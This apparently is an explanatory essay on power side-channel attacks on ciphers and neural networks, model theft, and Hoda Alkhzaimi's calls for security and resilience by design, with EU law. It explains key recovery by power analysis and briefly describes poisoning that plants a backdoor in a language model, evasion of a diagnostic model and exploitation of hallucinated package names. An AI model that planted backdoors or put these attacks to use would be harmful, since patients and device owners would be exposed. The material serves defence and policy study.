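A device that works as intended can also leak secrets. A chip's power use depends slightly on the data it is handling, and an attacker can measure that power use. Power use was the most researched side channel between 2015 and 2020, accounting for 36.5% of published work, according to *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025).

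In a simple model, power use rises with the Hamming weight, the number of ones among the bits in use. For example, a toy cipher could add a two-bit key to a two-bit text, bit by bit, as PRINTcipher does with its longer key. The table shows how many ones each possible key would produce.

| Key guess | Text 00 | Text 01 | Text 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
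| 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The attacker feeds in the three texts and measures 5.1, 4.0 and 5.2 milliwatts. Only the guess 01 predicts a high, a low and another high reading, so the key is 01. On a real chip, noise hides the pattern, so the attacker uses correlation power analysis, which means taking many measurements and calculating how strongly each guess's predictions correlate with them.

Power analysis is effective because the attacker can guess a key in pieces. AES-128, a widely used cipher, has a key of 16 bytes, and each byte has 256 possible values. Guessing one byte at a time takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, while guessing the whole key at once could take 2¹²⁸. Power analysis can work on a cipher with no known flaw, unlike the attack on PRINTcipher, which needed a flaw in the cipher's design.

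Alkhzaimi co-wrote *Side channel analysis of SPARX-64/128* for the AFRICACRYPT 2019 conference. SPARX-64/128 is a cipher for small devices, with 64-bit blocks and a 128-bit key. Its designers proved limits on how well two standard mathematical attacks can work against it, but those proofs do not cover attacks that measure power use. The cipher combines ordinary addition, bit rotation and bitwise addition, and some cryptographers hoped that ciphers of this type would naturally resist side-channel attacks. In *Examining the Practical Side Channel Resilience of ARX-boxes*, Yan and Oswald (2019) tested whether they do, and criticised earlier work for a simplistic assumption about the intermediate values a cipher computes.

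The SPARX paper covers correlation power analysis and a countermeasure called threshold implementation. The countermeasure splits each secret bit into several random shares that add up to it, and no part of the circuit handles all of them. With three shares, a secret bit of 1 might be split into 0, 1, 0 in one run and 1, 1, 1 in the next, so the power use of any one part is unrelated to the secret. SPARX relies on ordinary addition, which is harder to split than bitwise addition. The device can do bitwise addition on each share separately, but a carry in ordinary addition depends on several bits at once.

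### Deep learning as the attacker's tool

Alkhzaimi returned to power analysis five years later. The CSAuthors bibliography *Hoda Alkhzaimi* lists an August 2024 article in *Computers* on a "hybrid bagging resampling framework" for deep-learning attacks on AES-128.

The attacker starts with a device identical to the target, but with a known key. A neural network learns to predict the Hamming weight of one byte inside the cipher from the device's power readings, or traces. The attacker then records traces from the real target. Each of the 256 guesses for a key byte implies a certain Hamming weight for every trace. For each guess, the attacker adds up the log probabilities that the network assigns to those Hamming weights, then chooses the guess with the highest total.

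The difficulty is that some Hamming weights are much more common than others. Of the 256 possible byte values, 70 have four ones, 56 have three and 56 have five, but only one has none and one has eight. A network that always predicts four is right for 27% of random bytes but reveals nothing about the key.

The 2024 article tests several ways of resampling the traces to even out class sizes before training. SMOTE creates artificial traces by interpolating between a rare trace and a similar one of the same class, much as FIMBA moves gene readings towards those of another sample. SMOTEENN does the same and then deletes traces whose nearest neighbours mostly belong to other classes. Simpler methods duplicate rare traces or delete common ones. The researchers also tried adding random noise during training, which leaves the class sizes unequal.

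For each method, they trained 50 networks with randomly chosen settings and combined the best 5, 10 or 20, or all 50. They used two public datasets of traces from microcontrollers running AES-128. One had 50,000 training traces and the other had 43,000, and each had 1,000 test traces. They measured success by how many traces from the target the attacker needed before the correct key byte consistently ranked first.

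For single networks, resampling appeared to help a lot. The best ones needed more than 1,000 traces without it and about 200 with SMOTE. Combining networks mostly removed this advantage. On the first dataset, combinations of simple networks needed 94 traces with SMOTEENN and 102 with noise alone, but 250 with SMOTE and 400 with duplication. Attacks that deleted common traces from the training data never found the key byte, probably because too little data remained to learn from. In the second dataset, deletion left 160 traces in each of nine classes, or 1,440 out of 43,000.

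On the second dataset, combined networks without resampling gave the best result, needing 110 traces. The researchers count SMOTEENN as the best choice in only one of their four combinations of dataset and network type. Combining networks therefore seems to account for most of the improvement, but it requires training 50 of them.

Meier, Valencia and colleagues (2025) tackled the same imbalance with a different method in *Taking AI-Based Side-Channel Attacks to a New Dimension*. They report a significant improvement in attacks that don't need an identical device to practise on, which would make the imbalance less of an obstacle to real attackers.

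The low number of traces is the most worrying result for device makers. Both microcontrollers already used masking, which hides secret values behind random ones and rests on the same idea as threshold implementation. A neural network can get around simple masking by learning to combine leakage from the random value and the hidden one. The 2024 article doesn't test threshold implementation, so it doesn't show how well the protection discussed for SPARX would withstand such networks.

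### When the neural network is the target

Similar measurements can expose a neural network's parameters. Alkhzaimi's two side-channel papers are about ciphers, and none of the 18 titles in *Hoda Alkhzaimi* is about model theft. The link between those two papers and model theft is inferred from other researchers' findings.

Suppose a small medical instrument runs the made-up cancer model and multiplies each reading of gene A by its secret weight, 3. An attacker who holds the instrument chooses the readings. For each weight they guess, they predict the number of ones in each binary product, then check which guess best matches the power use. In a network with several layers, the attacker can use the recovered first layer to calculate the inputs to the second, then repeat the method. Doubling a binary number only shifts its digits, so weights of 3 and 6 give products with the same number of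 ones. The attacker has to tell these weights apart later, when the chip adds the product to another number.

Stealing a model is easier than recovering an encryption key in one respect, because a copy is still useful if its weights are slightly wrong, whereas a key must be exact. But an AES-128 key has only 16 bytes, and even a modest network can have a million weights, so small models on devices that attackers can hold are more exposed than large ones in guarded data centers. Attackers don't always need physical access, and researchers have carried out such attacks remotely on reprogrammable chips that several cloud customers share. Recognising a model is much easier than copying it. In one experiment, researchers distinguished 39 neural-network accelerators with 99.7% accuracy from readings of a chip's electrical current.

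An attacker who can only send queries may be able to copy a network's behavior without being able to determine its stored numbers. Suppose a network computes 3 × max(0, 3A + B − 0.2). By changing one input at a time, the attacker finds that once the output is above zero, it rises by 9 for each unit of A and by 3 for each unit of B. But a network that computes max(0, 9A + 3B − 0.6) gives the same output for every input. This is consistent with NIST's taxonomy, which states that exact extraction is impossible. An attacker who could also measure the chip's power use could tell the two networks apart, because the chip multiplies by different numbers in each.

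Splitting secrets into shares can protect a neural network, as it can a cipher. If a weight w is the sum of random shares w₁ and w₂, the chip can calculate w₁A and w₂A separately. The step max(0, …) is harder to split because it depends on the whole value, much as a carry does in SPARX. Using two shares also doubles the number of multiplications, which is a heavy burden on a battery-powered device. Splitting doesn't protect against attacks that use queries. An operator can limit those only by returning less information or allowing fewer queries.

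## Security by design: what Alkhzaimi asks of developers and governments

Most of the defences described so far require extra money or computing power, or reduce accuracy, and a developer can usually sell a model without them. Alkhzaimi called for cybersecurity by design to be mandatory throughout the development of any new technology, according to the short summary of a video in the World Economic Forum's *Cybersecurity 2023* (2023). The summary does not mention AI or who would enforce the mandate. No transcript of the video has been found, so this section relies on later statements for Alkhzaimi's reasoning.

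### From security to resilience

By October 2024, Alkhzaimi was asking for more than security by design. The World Economic Forum white paper *Navigating Cyber Resilience in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (2024), with Alkhzaimi and the Forum's Gretchen Bueermann as lead authors, calls security by design "no longer sufficient" because some attacks will succeed. It recommends "resilience by design", meaning systems that keep working during an attack and recover quickly. In The Innovator's *The Case For Designing A Resilience-By-Design Cybersecurity Strategy*, Alkhzaimi explains that this requires continuous monitoring, rapid response and learning from incidents.

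The white paper still recommends regulation that promotes security by design, so the 2023 demand stands. But it uses the new term, resilience by design, loosely. At one point it describes resilience by design as building security into every stage of development, which is what security by design already meant. It also lists data poisoning, model manipulation and adversarial attacks as threats to AI without proposing a specific defence against any of them.

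The table applies the demand to the made-up hospital model. Its measures come from the research on attacks and defences, not from Alkhzaimi's policy statements.

| Stage | What the demand would mean | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Track the origin of every training record and check that nobody has altered it | A trusted clinic sends wrong labels |
| Training | Attack the model, repair the weak spots and test each patient group separately | The repairs fail against a different attack |
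| Release | State the threat model and the accuracy under attack, and return the diagnosis without the score | An attacker copies the model with more queries |
| Operation | Limit who can edit records, log queries, keep an earlier version of the model and have doctors recheck some results | An altered record looks like any other |

Resilience matters most in the last row. A hospital that discovers poisoned training data can go back to an earlier, clean model if it kept one. Otherwise, its doctors must make every diagnosis themselves until someone trains a new model.

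### The argument at Davos

Alkhzaimi's fullest public statement on AI comes from a World Economic Forum panel in Davos on 22 January 2025. In the transcript published in Digital Watch's *Cutting through Cyber Complexity* (2025), the argument has five premises:

1. Companies gain more from reaching the market first than from making their tools secure, so they release early.
2. The public therefore gets unreliable tools. Alkhzaimi called AI "30% reliable" and objected that people excuse its hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) as poetic.
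3. Attackers can strike in seconds, while governments and companies take years to agree on a response.
4. Rules have little effect if nobody can establish who carried out an attack, or if the technology needed to comply does not exist. A law can grant a right to be forgotten, for example, but no algorithm can erase a person's traces from the internet.
5. Only a few regions have the hardware and research base to develop AI, and the rest of the world becomes a place to deploy it.

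Alkhzaimi concluded that regulation must become faster and more agile, and that governments should take digital threats as seriously as physical ones. Alkhzaimi did not say what faster regulation would look like, and did not repeat the call for a mandate.

### Incentives and reliability

Oscar López, Spain's minister for digital transformation, gave the panel's best evidence about incentives. He said that Spain's cybersecurity institute was testing hundreds of internet-connected toys and that half had security flaws. Parents can't see such a flaw in a shop, so a manufacturer that pays to fix it gains few extra sales. Alkhzaimi had made a similar point about countries in The National's *UAE targets long-term cyber resilience in face of hacking threat* (2024), saying that those seeking a first-mover advantage tend to sacrifice security and reliability.

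Alkhzaimi's contrast at Davos between fast-moving companies and slow, responsible researchers is oversimplified. Anthropic, a commercial AI developer, helped run the study that found 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor.

The 30% figure was given without a source or a specific task, and reliability varies enormously between tasks. In January 2025, the month of the panel, Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a difficult test on which the best model scored 8%. A year earlier, the cancer classifiers that Skovorodnikov and Alkhzaimi attacked had correctly classified over 99% of unaltered samples. Scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* have since risen sharply, so the 30% figure would also be a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

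The remarks also group hallucination and bias, which need no attacker, with evasion and poisoning, which do. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) separates adversarial from non-adversarial causes, and the hospital model shows why the distinction matters. If a badly calibrated machine reads gene A 0.2 too low, the model misses the patient's cancer, just as it does when an attacker lowers the reading by the same amount. The hospital can find the faulty machine by testing it on known samples and fix it by recalibrating it. Neither step stops the attacker, who alters only the chosen patient's record.

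A model's mistakes can sometimes create security risks. A coding assistant may invent the name of a software package, and an attacker who notices can publish malware under that name. Making the assistant more accurate would then also make it more secure, but a model that never hallucinates could still contain a backdoor.

### Speed and the cost of attacks

Alkhzaimi's example of a fast attack was the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company. The final step of such an attack can be quick, but preparing for it takes longer. Investigators found that the attackers had entered Colonial's network on 29 April, eight days before the ransom note appeared. Defenders who monitor their networks therefore have some time to act, which supports the case for monitoring but weakens the comparison between seconds and years. Arab News' *Cybersecurity technology needs to move faster, says WEF panel*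 (2025) reports Alkhzaimi as saying that systems take months and years to rebuild, but in the transcript she says it takes years to get the public and private sectors to work together.

It is easier to confirm that rules are slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its security requirements for some systems will not apply until August 2028. Malaysia was much faster. Its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told the panel that the government had put a cybersecurity bill before parliament in March 2024 and that the bill was already law.

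In 2020, attackers tampered with software updates from the US company SolarWinds. Alkhzaimi linked the attack to NATO and said that it disrupted about 18,000 participants and cost around €10 billion. Both figures need correcting or qualifying. SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed the tampered update, but the White House later said that the attackers had gone on to compromise only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. No source for the €10 billion has been found. Alkhzaimi may have confused the attack with NotPetya, a 2017 attack that also spread through a software update and that the White House estimated had cost $10 billion.

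The other figure was $3 trillion to $10 trillion for cybercrime, which Alkhzaimi compared to Germany's GDP. It matches a well-known projection by the research company Cybersecurity Ventures, which put the annual cost at $3 trillion in 2015 and expected $10.5 trillion by 2025. The white paper also forecasts more than $10 trillion a year by 2025. Neither figure is a count of actual losses. Alkhzaimi's argument would hold even if the number were much lower, because the issue for regulation is whether those who build insecure products pay for the damage.

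### Attribution and unequal access

Robert M. Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, gave the panel an example of the attribution problem. After an explosion at a refinery, investigators may be unable to tell a cyberattack from a maintenance fault or a contractor's mistake, because the relevant data is lost unless the company was already collecting it. A hospital that keeps no log of changes to patient records would have the same difficulty identifying an evasion attack.

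Weak attribution undermines laws that punish attackers much more than it undermines laws about design. A regulator can fine a toy manufacturer for a known flaw without finding out who exploited it. Weak attribution therefore supports the 2023 call for a mandate better than it supports Alkhzaimi's general doubts about regulation. The objection about missing technology is more serious for machine learning. A government can order developers to prevent adversarial examples, but nobody knows how to do that reliably.

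To address unequal access, Alkhzaimi asked for open research platforms and room for governments and small companies to build their own security tools. The white paper similarly recommends that countries develop their own technology. This could help with security, because a defender needs full access to a model to search it for a planted trigger, and a country that only buys finished systems may not get that access. But building a model domestically does not keep poisoned documents out of its training data, and a small national developer may have fewer people to look for them.

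Alkhzaimi offers the United Arab Emirates as a better example, telling The National that it takes a more holistic view of technology. The white paper includes case studies of the UAE, Singapore and the manufacturer Schneider Electric. Its contributors include an adviser at Dubai's electronic security agency, the deputy head of Singapore's cybersecurity agency and Schneider's security chief. None of the case studies reports a fall in successful attacks, so they don't show that the policy works.

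### Objections from the panel

Jay Chaudhry, who runs the security company Zscaler, accepted some regulation but called over-regulation "always bad". He argued that companies already have a reason to do well, because otherwise they fail. But he also said that developers need to embed security in their applications from the start, which is the closest anyone on the panel came to the 2023 call. The disagreement is about whether governments should force developers to do so. The insecure toys are a good counterexample to his argument, since customers can punish only the failures they notice. But the white paper also warns that over-regulation can stifle innovation, without specifying what level of regulation would be excessive.

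Lee objected that companies worry about AI attacks while neglecting basic measures. Lee said many infrastructure operators cannot see what is happening inside their own plants. Alkhzaimi has no real answer to this. The white paper ends with 15 recommendations but doesn't rank them, which is little help to an organisation that can afford only three. The research on genomics models supports Lee's objection. An attacker has to edit a patient's record to carry out FIMBA, so controlling who can edit records may protect a hospital better than expensive adversarial training.

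Deo defended legislation. Malaysia's Cyber Security Act requires operators of critical infrastructure to meet security standards and penalises those that do not. Alkhzaimi shares the aim, but Deo also said that individuals, small businesses and industries have different needs, which is a problem for a mandate covering "any new technology". A toy and a cancer model face different attackers, so one set of rules would either be too vague to enforce or fit one of them badly.

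### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the closest existing law to the 2023 call, although the European Commission proposed it in September 2022, before Alkhzaimi's video. It covers hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers must design, develop and maintain these products with appropriate cybersecurity. The duty to report problems already applies. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains that manufacturers must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe security incident or that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and a full notification within 72 hours.

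Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust against errors and faults, and secure against attack throughout their life cycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. It separates faults from attacks, which Alkhzaimi combined. The text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, addresses machine learning directly by listing data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Developers must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to these attacks, so the law already includes part of what Alkhzaimi calls resilience.

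| Requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 |
| Article 15, stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | 11 December 2027 |
| Article 15, high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, only the reporting duty is in effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the dates for Article 15 and describes the July 2026 amendment that postponed them. The general date had been August 2026. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing the technical standards that developers need to comply. This is a milder form of Alkhzaimi's point about missing technology. Article 15 does not state how accurate a model must remain under attack, and writing a standard is difficult when defences that work against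 one attack fail against the next. Nolte and colleagues also find shortcomings in the article's provisions and want closer links between its legal terms and machine-learning research.

These laws leave considerable gaps. Products sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from most of the Cyber Resilience Act unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. An insecure toy already in the shops can therefore stay on sale, though its manufacturer must report attacks on it. The act also excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules, and Article 15 of the AI Act probably won't apply to a hospital's diagnostic model until August 2028. Article 15 doesn't cover most everyday uses of chatbots, because they are not high-risk. Article 55 requires cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models but sets no standard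 for accuracy, so it does not address the hallucinations Alkhzaimi complained about at Davos.

### The cost and limits of proof

People often argue against mandating secure design because of its cost. The strictest form of secure design is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. A computer can check every step of the proof. Writing the proof also exposes bugs, because a property can't be proved if a bug makes it false. This has usually taken experts years, and verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years. AI models can now write these proofs, which should make verification cheaper for ordinary software.

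Each proof covers only a stated property under stated conditions. For example, it might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size, without covering larger inputs. For the hospital, a similar proof could establish that the software always computes 3A + B − 0.2 correctly and never crashes, but not that 3 is the right weight. If poisoned data has changed the formula to A + B − 0.4, the verified program will correctly compute the wrong formula. The proof also would not rule out leaks through power use.

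Developers can sometimes prove that small changes to the input will not change the model's diagnosis. Suppose an attacker can change each gene reading by at most e. The score can then fall by at most 3e + e = 4e, so a patient with a score of 0.5 keeps the correct diagnosis as long as e is below 0.125. For a large neural network, such limits are much harder to calculate and often too small to be useful. They also protect only against small changes, and FIMBA may change some readings by a lot. A full guarantee would require proving that the model gives the right diagnosis for every possible patient, but nobody can completely define in mathematical terms which gene readings mean cancer.
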